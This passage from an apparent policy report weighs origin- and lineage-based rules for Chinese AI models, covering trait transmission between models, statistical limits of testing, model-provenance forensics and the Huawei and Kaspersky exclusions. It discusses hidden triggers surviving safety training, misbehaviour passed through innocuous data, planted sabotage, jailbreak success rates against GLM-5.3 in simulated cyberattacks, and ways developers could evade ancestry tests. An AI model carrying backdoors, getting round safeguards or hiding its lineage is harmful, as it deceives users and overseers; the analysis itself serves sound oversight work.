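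### Traits that pass from one model to another

An origin rule becomes harder to apply once developers build on each other's work. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, on the full R1's answers. Training on that text had given a model that began with American weights the same political biases as the Chinese developer's full model, often in a stronger form.

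Removing every political answer from the training text may not solve this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any sequence that broke strict formatting rules. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. The fine-tuned model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before, although the training data never mentioned owls. Misbehaviour passed between models in the same way.

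The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. Making a model love owls shifts its weights slightly in some direction. When a copy that starts from the same weights learns to imitate the altered model, even on unrelated numbers, its weights move partly in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that, for a small enough training step, the copy's change never points away from the original change. Unrelated models don't share starting weights, so training one on the other's numbers generally doesn't pass on the preference.

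This finding gives some support to a lineage rule. If Cursor built a model on Kimi's weights and trained it on text from another Kimi model, Cursor's model could acquire traits that no inspection of the text would reveal. An unrelated American model trained on the same text would probably not acquire them, although it could still pick up any slant visible in the text, as the smaller R1 did.

Further training can remove some traits, though perhaps not completely. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original had avoided. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 70-billion-parameter version and found that the full model no longer censored itself, but a compressed copy gave refusals that followed the Chinese Communist Party line. Researchers who planted hidden triggers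 in test models have also found that later safety training does not reliably remove them. A buyer should therefore test the exact file it will run, since compression alone can change how a model behaves.

In the September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory is about how these models were trained, and it does not compare their behaviour with that of American open models. If the allegation is true, a model's nationality is less informative, because some of the Chinese models' capabilities came from American models.

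### What a clean test can prove

If a model fails each request independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

If Airbnb's Qwen assistant passed 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 24 bad answers among its 80,000 exchanges a day. To be confident of fewer than one bad answer a year, Airbnb would need about 88 million tests without a failure. Generating the answers would cost only about $130,000, at 3,000 tokens each and 50 cents per million tokens. Checking them would be much harder. A grading program that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would send 88,000 good answers to human reviewers. CrowdStrike's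 grader was 91% accurate on a sample of 85.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. CrowdStrike's 30,250 requests per model covered only 50 coding tasks. If a model wrote safe code in every test, 3/30,250 would suggest a failure rate below 0.01%. But if the model always failed on certain kinds of task that made up 5% of real work, 50 randomly chosen tasks would include none of them about 8% of the time, however often the testers repeated each prompt. The relevant bound for such faults is 3/50, or 6%.

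This arithmetic does not depend on who made the model, so the limits of testing cannot by themselves justify a rule based on origin. They do make the assumed likelihood of sabotage before testing more important. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of models from Chinese developers and 0.1% of models from American developers contain planted sabotage, and that a good test catches half of the cases. About 1% of the Chinese models that pass would still contain sabotage, compared with 0.05% of the American ones. The test roughly halves both risks, but the risk from the Chinese models remains about 20 times as high.

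Whether that difference matters depends on how much damage sabotage would do. For a restaurant that would lose $1,000, the Chinese model adds about $10 of expected loss, which a lower price easily covers. For a power company that would lose $1 billion, it adds almost $10 million. The 2% and 0.1% are invented, and no public test has measured the real figures. Supporters of an origin rule infer a higher figure for China from the state's motive and legal powers, but officials can learn little from these about how large the difference is.

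### Risks from people who use the model to attack

A bank that uses a Chinese model risks the model failing, but a bank that has never used one can still lose money to a criminal who does. These risks call for different rules, and some of the most alarming test results concern the risk from criminals.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded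 company would be a harder target.

Zhipu went further with GLM-5.3, released later that summer. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen their safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay does not seem to have helped much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got round the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

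Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, a competing model. The House chairmen's foreword appears to rely on the same work when it cites a September finding by an unnamed "American frontier AI developer". Others have confirmed the finding about ability. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and in tests by the security firm Irregular it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). On safeguards, though, Anthropic compared an open model with closed ones, so an American open model might have done just as badly. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, which is true wherever the developer is based.

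Open models are also catching up with closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Across all types of tasks, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

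A domestic ban on use would not stop these attackers, who can download the weights anyway. It might slightly weaken security. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities help defenders, and a small firm looking for flaws in its own systems may not be able to afford an American model.

### Evidence that would change minds

CAISI could answer much of the question, with little new equipment, by running Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability and age on the same servers, once with no added filters and once with the same filter on each. Every model would get the same hijacking attacks, and the same coding tasks with and without politically sensitive phrases. If the gap closed when the filters matched, openness would be the cause. If results varied more between companies than between countries, safety training would be the likelier explanation. A gap that persisted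 across several Chinese developers and several generations of models would be evidence that the country matters.

Critics of an origin rule should reconsider if such a gap appeared in work with no political content, if there were proof that a developer had planted a harmful behaviour at a government's request, or if evidence showed that harmful traits usually survive the further training that companies such as Cursor carry out. Any of these would justify a wider exclusion than the present evidence does, at least until developers showed that they had fixed the fault.

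Supporters of an origin rule should soften their position if Chinese open models matched American ones in these tests over successive releases, and if fine-tuning removed the political effects from finished products. Some would not, because, like the House Homeland Security Committee, they fear behaviour that ordinary tests miss. That fear may be justified, but if no test result could count against it, regulators cannot use it to decide which uses are dangerous enough to justify a ban. Supporters could make their claim testable by saying what else would reassure them, such as independent access to a developer's training records or a year of logs from a model running under strict controls.

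## Can a model's ancestry be defined and proved?

To apply a lineage rule to a product like Composer 2, an official needs a definition of descent and a way to establish descent when the seller says nothing or denies it. Further training changes a model by degrees, so any line between the original model and a new one is partly arbitrary. The evidence depends on what an investigator can obtain, and some of the best tests need files that only the developer has.

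### When a derived model becomes a new one

Officials already draw similar lines for other purposes. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not specify who is responsible after another company fine-tunes the model. To address this, the European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 under which that company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

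If the original took B units of computing and the modification took M, the condition is M > B/3, meaning the modification accounts for more than a quarter of the total. Cursor attributed about a quarter of Composer 2's computing to Kimi, so its own training used about three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold.

Many developers don't publish how much computing they used to train their models. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies such a model compares its own computing with a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models), and with a third of 10²³ if it does not. An American company that used 10²⁴ operations to modify a Chinese model whose training computation is unknown would count as a new provider if the original model did not pose systemic risk, but not if it did.

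The European Commission chose its threshold to decide who has to write documentation. A new provider documents only its own changes and new training data, and the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers. Companies therefore benefit from staying below it. If a ban on Chinese models used the same threshold, companies would benefit from exceeding it, because their product would then be exempt from the ban. They could exceed it by running a long training job with steps so small that the weights barely change.

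US export law sets its limits by value. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, generally exempts foreign-made software if controlled American software makes up 10% or less of its value, or 25% or less for shipments to most countries. Applying this test to Composer 2 would mean reversing it to measure the Chinese content of an American product.

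The result then depends on how officials value the Chinese part. Kimi K2.5 is free to download, so the Chinese share would be zero if they valued it by price. If they valued each part by the computing used to make it, Kimi would account for about 25% of Composer 2 and 15% of Composer 2.5. Both shares are above the lower limit and within the higher one, though Composer 2 is only just within it. Cursor could also argue that Kimi was an input to production, since BIS does not count technology or source code that a company used to design or produce the software. Published software is exempt from the export rules, so a provenance rule that copied this exemption would not cover any open-weight model.

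Customs law looks for the last country in which a product underwent a substantial transformation, which in American law means becoming a new article with a different name, character or use. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Spanish corks were still corks after a brewer had cleaned and treated them in America to make them fit for bottled beer. Composer 2 has a new name, but courts treat that as weak evidence, so the renaming that the House committees complain about would count for little. Its use is narrower than Kimi's. Whether its character changed is debatable, because it is much better at working in Cursor's editor but has the same internal structure.

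| Rule | What it measures | Result for Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | The modifier's computing against the original's | Cursor is the provider of a new model |
| US export limits, reversed | Chinese share of the product's value | Exempt at the download price, borderline if valued by computing |
| Substantial transformation | Change of name, character or use | Arguable either way |

None of these rules measures whether a harmful trait survived the further training, which is what a security official cares about. A more useful definition would count a model as a descendant if its developer started training from the ancestor's weights or mixed them in, however much computing came later. The seller should then have to name the ancestor. Whether the model should also be restricted depends on its use and on test results for the finished model. The DHS order's phrase "developed using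 DeepSeek implementations" is looser, because it doesn't specify whether DeepSeek's weights must have been used.

A definition that depends on weights leaves out distillation. Legislators who want to cover it should say so separately, since it needs different evidence.

### How the link between Composer 2 and Kimi came out

Outsiders learned of Composer 2's base model from a label the developer Fynn intercepted, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Fynn wrote, "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," in a post that drew 2.6 million views.

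According to VentureBeat, Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the link within hours. The company later published its technical report but, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, has not disclosed the additional data behind Composer 2.5.

The label was accurate, but without the confession it would have been weak evidence, because a company can quickly rename a model and a competitor could fake a screenshot. If Cursor had kept the block in place and denied everything, outsiders could only have compared the model's answers with Kimi's, because Cursor does not publish Composer's weights. Checking was easier for the House committees, which could ask Anysphere for documents and briefings.

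Few models come with reliable labels of their ancestry. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, has an optional field for a model's base, but nobody verifies what is entered. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models there listed no parent.

### Comparing the weights

Investigators who have two models' weights can compare them directly. Training normally starts from random numbers, so models that start from different ones end up with unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

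In an invented example where each model has only three weights, the original is (2, −1, 3) and the suspect is (2.1, −0.9, 2.8), so their similarity is 0.998. An unrelated model with weights (1, 3, 0.4) scores 0.02 against the original. Bin Adil and Aamir found the same contrast in real models with billions of weights. A compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

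Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all of it, which would take about 15 gigabytes. They tested 15 public models with documented parents against eight possible bases each. The tool matched all 13 true pairs and flagged none of the 107 false ones. This is a good result, but the trial was small. By the 3/*n* rule, no false alarms among 107 false pairs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%.

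A similarity score also needs a threshold, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a principled way to set one. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that two models began from independent random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of computing units in an arbitrary order, so shuffling them and rewiring their connections to match would not change the model's answers. Unit 57 of a fine-tuned copy should resemble unit 57 of the original more than it resembles the original's other units, whereas unrelated models should show no such match.

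The simplest version of the test shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. If the original order matches the other model better than all 99 shuffles do, the p-value, which is the chance of such a good match between unrelated models, is 1 in 100. Faster versions give far smaller p-values. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same structure as Meta's Llama 7B and identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for the related pairs were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so an investigator could set a very strict threshold and still miss none of these pairs.

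One of the related models was Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, including the stage that produced an intermediate model, Code Llama. That was 37.5% of the training Llama 2 originally received, which is above the Commission's one-third threshold. If a single outside company had done all of that further training, the EU guidelines would presume that Llemma was a new model, although its origin would still be plain from its weights.

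A company that wanted to hide a model's ancestry could shuffle the units, which defeats the simple comparison. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches the corresponding units. It has no exact mathematical guarantee, but it identified every related pair, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) offers a faster method that shuffling doesn't affect. On 45 pairs of small language models, it separated all 21 related pairs from the 24 unrelated ones, and it correctly classified ten public Llama 2 relatives and lookalikes.

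Thakur and Khoury stress that their score can show that two models share ancestry, but not which came from the other. If Composer 2 and Kimi matched, an investigator would need the release dates to tell which came first. Two models can also match because they share a common ancestor. An American product fine-tuned from Meta's Llama would match the smaller R1 model that DeepSeek built on the same Llama, even though the product contained nothing from China. To avoid wrongly accusing the product's developer, an investigator can also test Llama and check whether the product is closer to Llama or to the R1 model.

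Merging two models need not hide their ancestry. If a developer combines 70% of model A with 30% of model B, each weight in the result is 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*, so an investigator who has A and B can solve for the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one public merge to within 0.011 of the published figures. The evidence is weaker if the developer then trains the merged model further. On their scale, an exact merge scores near 1 and a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, while an ordinary fine-tune with no second parent scores about 0.25 by chance. They classify a model as a merge only if it scores above 0.30.

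### Comparing the answers

Investigators may be able to see only a hosted model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare the first token each model produces after the same random prompts. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because any model would complete them the same way.

The method works as follows:

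1. Send the suspect and the possible parent the same prompts, say 3,000, and record how often their next tokens agree.
2. Do the same with the suspect and several control models that are definitely not its ancestors.
3. For each control, test the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control.
4. Report descent only if the test rejects this hypothesis for every control, after a correction for running several tests at once.

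Suppose the suspect model agrees with Kimi on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 38%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the seven-point gap is 5.5 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. When the tester had to pick the parent from many candidates, 90% to 95% of the models flagged as descendants really were descendants (precision), and the test flagged 80% to 90% of the real descendants (recall). When the tester started with a single suspected parent, precision came close to 100%.

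More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because a larger sample also detects the slight resemblance between unrelated models that learned from similar text. The controls mattered even more, and with only four chosen at random, precision on the more varied set of models fell below 10%. A competitor that ran the test and chose the controls could make almost any rival look guilty, for example by comparing a rival's coding model with Kimi and a few general chatbots. An agency should choose the controls itself and publish them.

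The method did worse when *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested it on 770 pairs of public models. With one false alarm allowed per hundred unrelated pairs, it caught only 19.4% of the descendants. Much of the problem was the prompt format, because some models expect a conversation and others expect plain text to continue. When every model received plain text, the method went from ranking related pairs above unrelated ones little better than chance to doing so nearly perfectly. Someone testing a hosted product may not control that format.

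Zhang and colleagues' own method looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher might to spot copied exam papers. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the possible parent confidently picks a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely pick, then count how often the suspect makes the same mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10. Across the 770 pairs, the method caught 87.8% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They assumed nobody was trying to evade the method, but a company that knew the pool of questions could train its model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement.

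### Traces of the training order

Unrelated models trained on similar data can give similar answers, so any comparison of answers can mislead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this problem by testing for the random order in which one developer fed in its training text, because unrelated models cannot share that order.

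Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuning does not erase the pattern. To test whether a suspect model derives from another developer's model, the tester takes passages from that developer's training data, measures the probability the suspect assigns to each one, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passages' position in the training order. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of that training run. If it is, and the developer shuffled its data, any correlation is due to chance, even if the suspect was trained on exactly the same text in another order.

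The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them statistically significant. A correlation of 0.01 across a million passages is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million, so the test detected about 85% of them at a very strict threshold. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting text. The researchers also found that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated.

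However, the tester needs the original developer's training data in the order it was used. To prove that an American product descends from Kimi, the US government would need Moonshot's training records, and Moonshot has little reason to help enforce a ban on its own models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could release only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. The method would be more useful to Moonshot itself, if it wanted to prove that somebody had used Kimi without permission.

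### Retraining and distillation

The tests fail in different circumstances:

| Test | Heavy retraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Zhu and colleagues; Thakur and Khoury) | Found Llemma after 37.5% extra training | No match, because the student has its own starting weights |
| Next tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Loses sensitivity as answers change | May match, without showing that any weights passed on |
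| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Covers ordinary fine-tuning, not deliberate evasion | Counts distilled models as related |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Found OLMo models after long further training, with many more queries | Probably little trace |

The same distilled model can therefore count as unrelated to its teacher under one test and related under another. Both results are correct, because the tests define "related" differently. If a statute said only "derived from", a competitor could choose whichever test gave the answer it wanted.

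Newer methods fill some gaps. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test based on the internal patterns behind a model's refusals. The test identified most of 76 derived models and withstood fine-tuning, compression and merging, but it is vulnerable when somebody removes the safety training, as a criminal would.

Distillation is easier to prove if the original developer prepares for it. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a hidden pattern that the developer plants in a model before release. A student model could inherit the pattern from the teacher's answers even if the distiller never asked the secret questions used to test for it, as long as some of the training questions touched on the subject the developer chose. The method detected the pattern in all 57 trials with marked models and raised no false alarms on three unmarked ones, though three are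 far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The method also can't help with models released without the pattern, or settle the distillation charges that American companies now make against Chinese competitors.

### Records made during training

All of these tests check for ancestry after a model has been trained. The developer can instead keep a record during training. The best-known scheme for this is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, along with the settings and data for each stretch of training. If it also publishes a hash of each copy at the time, it cannot swap in a different copy later.

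To check the record, an auditor picks some stretches of training at random, reruns each one from its saved copy of the model and sees whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The two will not be identical, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. The auditor therefore has to allow a margin of error, which a cheat may try to exploit.

Suppose a developer recorded its training run as 1,000 stretches of equal cost and faked 10% of them. An auditor who reran 20 at random would have a 12% chance of missing every fake (0.9²⁰). Rerunning 44 would reduce that chance to 1%. If the whole run cost $10 million, rerunning those 44 would cost about $440,000, which a large developer could afford but a start-up might not.

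The first saved copy of the model is the most informative. It contains random numbers if the company trained from scratch, or Kimi's weights if it started from Kimi, and the auditor can match those weights to Moonshot's published file. A wrongly accused company could use its training record to prove its innocence, which no test of outputs can do. The auditor also has to see the data to rerun the training, and that data could show whether the company trained on another model's answers.

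No one can produce this record afterwards, because the finished weights don't contain the earlier versions, and repeating the run would cost as much as the first one and still not reproduce the same numbers. Thakur and Khoury point out that models already in circulation lack the necessary records. A government can require such records from companies that want to sell to it in future, but it cannot get one for Kimi K2.5 unless Moonshot kept it and agrees to share it. A signed record like the one Northline would keep is cheaper, but the buyer has to trust whoever signs it.

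### How many of the accused would be innocent

A test that is usually right can still produce many wrong accusations if few products break the rule. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 AI products, of which 500 descend from a barred model. If the test catches 85% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500, the agency would make 425 correct accusations and 190 wrong ones. About 31% of its accusations would be wrong, and it would miss 75 real descendants.

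In general, if a share *d* of products are descendants, the test catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

share of accused who are innocent = *f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + *cd*)

The share of the accused who are innocent depends heavily on *d*. If only 50 of the 10,000 products were descendants, it would be about 82%. With 500 descendants, and the 87.8% detection rate and 1% false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues report, it would be 18%. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues measured also depends on the mix of models they tested, so an agency can't assume that it would hold for its own suppliers.

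Repeated testing makes a false match more likely. If a rival compares a product with 20 barred models, and each comparison has an independent 2% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 33%. The rival can then publish the match without disclosing the other 19 comparisons.

By the same formula, a test is more useful if an agency applies it only to products it already has other evidence about, such as a model name in intercepted traffic. Perhaps half of those products will be descendants, and then only about 2% of the agency's accusations would be wrong. A second test also helps if it fails for different reasons. If the errors were independent, repeating the test on the 615 flagged products would leave 361 correct accusations and about four wrong ones. But two tests that compare answers would probably make the same mistake about two models that learned from similar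 text, so the second test should use the weights.

### From suspicion to penalty

A match between two models' answers, a leaked name or a blank where the base model should be named can justify an inquiry. The agency could privately ask the company which weights it started from and give it time to reply. It should not announce the inquiry, because up to a third of the suspected companies may have done nothing wrong.

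If the company denies the link, the agency needs the weights. Companies will resist handing them over, but a neutral laboratory could run the comparison on the company's own computers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs to keep only about 1.5 megabytes of samples per model, too little to rebuild the model. The laboratory would have to check that the samples came from the model customers use. If the company refuses any check, the agency can decline to buy the product, but a refusal alone should not count as proof of fraud.

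A penalty should require a strong weight match with a named ancestor, a comparison with that ancestor's relatives to rule out a shared parent, and replication by a second laboratory. The company should see the method and controls and be able to respond with its training records. Even then, the match proves only descent, so punishing a false statement would also require evidence that the company knew it was false.

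Similar answers should never be enough to prove distillation, because unrelated models can learn them from the same public text. An agency would need records of the queries, access to the training data, or a planted pattern whose false-alarm rate independent testers had measured on many models known not to be distilled from the original.

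## What the Huawei and Kaspersky exclusions achieved and cost

The United States has excluded technology suppliers on security grounds before. It began acting against Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of phone-network equipment, in 2012, and against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2017. It did not publish proof in either case that the company had sabotaged an American customer. As with Chinese AI models, officials acted mainly because of what a foreign government could make the supplier do.

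### From a warning to a law

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter denying that it was a security risk and asking the US government to investigate it. The House Intelligence Committee did, and its *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012) agreed with Huawei that the country could not trust the company's equipment without a full investigation. The committee complained that Huawei and ZTE had not answered its questions properly. It advised federal agencies and their contractors to keep both companies' equipment out of their systems, urged private carriers to buy elsewhere, and put some of its evidence in a classified annex. The advice was not binding, and small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap.

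Congress made the advice compulsory for the government in August 2018. Section 889 of that year's defence act barred agencies from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment from August 2019, and from hiring companies that used it themselves from August 2020. A firm that cleaned federal offices could lose its contract because its headquarters had a Huawei switchboard.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet companies, dealt with private networks. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, required the FCC to publish a list of dangerous equipment and pay smaller carriers to replace what they had. In June 2020 the FCC designated Huawei and ZTE as security threats, which barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on their products. It published the list in March 2021 with five Chinese companies on it and added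 Kaspersky a year later.

### Why the removal took so long

In an early FCC survey, carriers estimated that replacement would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. By the time carriers applied, Congress had made larger ones eligible too, and the approved estimates came to $4.98 billion. The FCC therefore gave each successful applicant 39.5% of its estimate in 2022. A carrier with an approved estimate of $10 million would have received $3.95 million and had to find the rest elsewhere or wait for more funding.

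The rest of the money came in 2025, after Congress let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion. The smaller carriers then had full funding and until 8 May 2026 to finish. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*, the agency has since repaid the loan with money from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies, which raised $3.572 billion.

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) has the latest figures. By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified that 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, were free of the listed equipment, up from 13 in the December 2025 report. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the estimated cost. Most of the other carriers received extensions. In the latest status updates, 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier, while smaller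 numbers cited labour shortages, weather and permits.

A shortage of money explains much of the delay. Completions rose fourfold soon after full funding arrived, although the approaching deadline must also have helped. The paperwork was heavy too. Carriers had filed 57,743 claims by the end of May, and reviewers check them against invoices and a catalogue of normal prices. These checks seem to have worked, since the FCC found less than 0.1% of payments improper, but small carriers need staff to produce the invoices.

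Even physical equipment can go missing. A Utah broadband provider agreed to pay $11,000 to settle an FCC probe after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

The security benefit is much harder to measure than the cost. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which had largely avoided Huawei. The group exploited known flaws in equipment from suppliers such as Cisco, an American company. Excluding Huawei did not keep these attackers out, but it may still have been worthwhile, since a manufacturer that cooperated with them could have given them easier and quieter access.

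### What Britain's inspectors found

Britain inspected Huawei's products for a decade before it excluded them. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, held high-level security clearances. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the centre examined. When the centre's staff found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time.

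The HCSEC Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the work each year. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board judged that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 it could give only "limited assurance", and in 2019 it saw no material progress on the problems it had raised.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes those problems. Four British phone companies were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to study each one. They also had to check that the code they read was the code in use, so they rebuilt programs from Huawei's source code and compared the results with what the company had shipped. They had done this for eight product builds by the end of 2019.

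In the same year they found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, and phone companies had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed the flaws in Britain but introduced another major one in the process. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It knew of no case of anyone exploiting them in Britain. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* credited Huawei with steady progress on specific faults but found no overall improvement in quality. The next report went unpublished for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

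The centre worked well as a source of evidence. Public officials set its priorities, Huawei sat on the board that approved the findings, and no competitor supplied the tests. But after ten years of access to source code, inspectors still could not tell whether Huawei would obey a future order from Beijing, because inspectors can only examine what a supplier has already made.

### Britain's cap and deadlines

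In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer parts of 5G and fibre networks, but to keep it out of the core, where the most sensitive functions run. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment redesigned around unfamiliar parts, and in July ministers ordered Huawei out of 5G by the end of 2027. A change in American trade policy had therefore led Britain to reverse its decision, although Huawei's conduct had not changed.

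The order became law in October 2022, when the government served notices on 35 phone and broadband companies (UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022)):

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| No new Huawei equipment in 5G networks | Immediate |
| No Huawei in mobile networks serving sensitive national security sites | 28 January 2023 |
| At most 35% Huawei in 5G access networks | 31 July 2023 |
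| At most 35% Huawei in full-fibre access networks | 31 October 2023 |
| No Huawei in the network core | 31 December 2023 |
| No Huawei in 5G | 31 December 2027 |

The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* sets out how to calculate the cap. If a company has 6,000 large masts with 5G, at most 2,100 may use Huawei equipment. It has to repeat the calculation for small masts and for traffic, so it cannot comply by putting Huawei on its busiest masts and another supplier on the rest.

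Ministers also gave reasons for each requirement. They explained that a cap below 35% would endanger the networks because there were too few other suppliers, and that they could manage the risk in fibre more easily than in 5G. They postponed the core and fibre deadlines after phone companies warned of outages. The necessity test requires this kind of reasoning, but the DHS order against DeepSeek contains little of it for models that agencies run themselves.

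### The European Union's toolbox

In January 2020 the EU adopted a "toolbox" of recommended measures for 5G security. Member states were to assess their suppliers' risk and restrict the high-risk ones in sensitive parts of the network. By mid-2023 only ten of the 27 had used their powers to restrict suppliers. BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* cites Sweden as a country that effectively excluded certain suppliers. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its phone companies on removing Huawei and ZTE from their core networks by the end of 2026.

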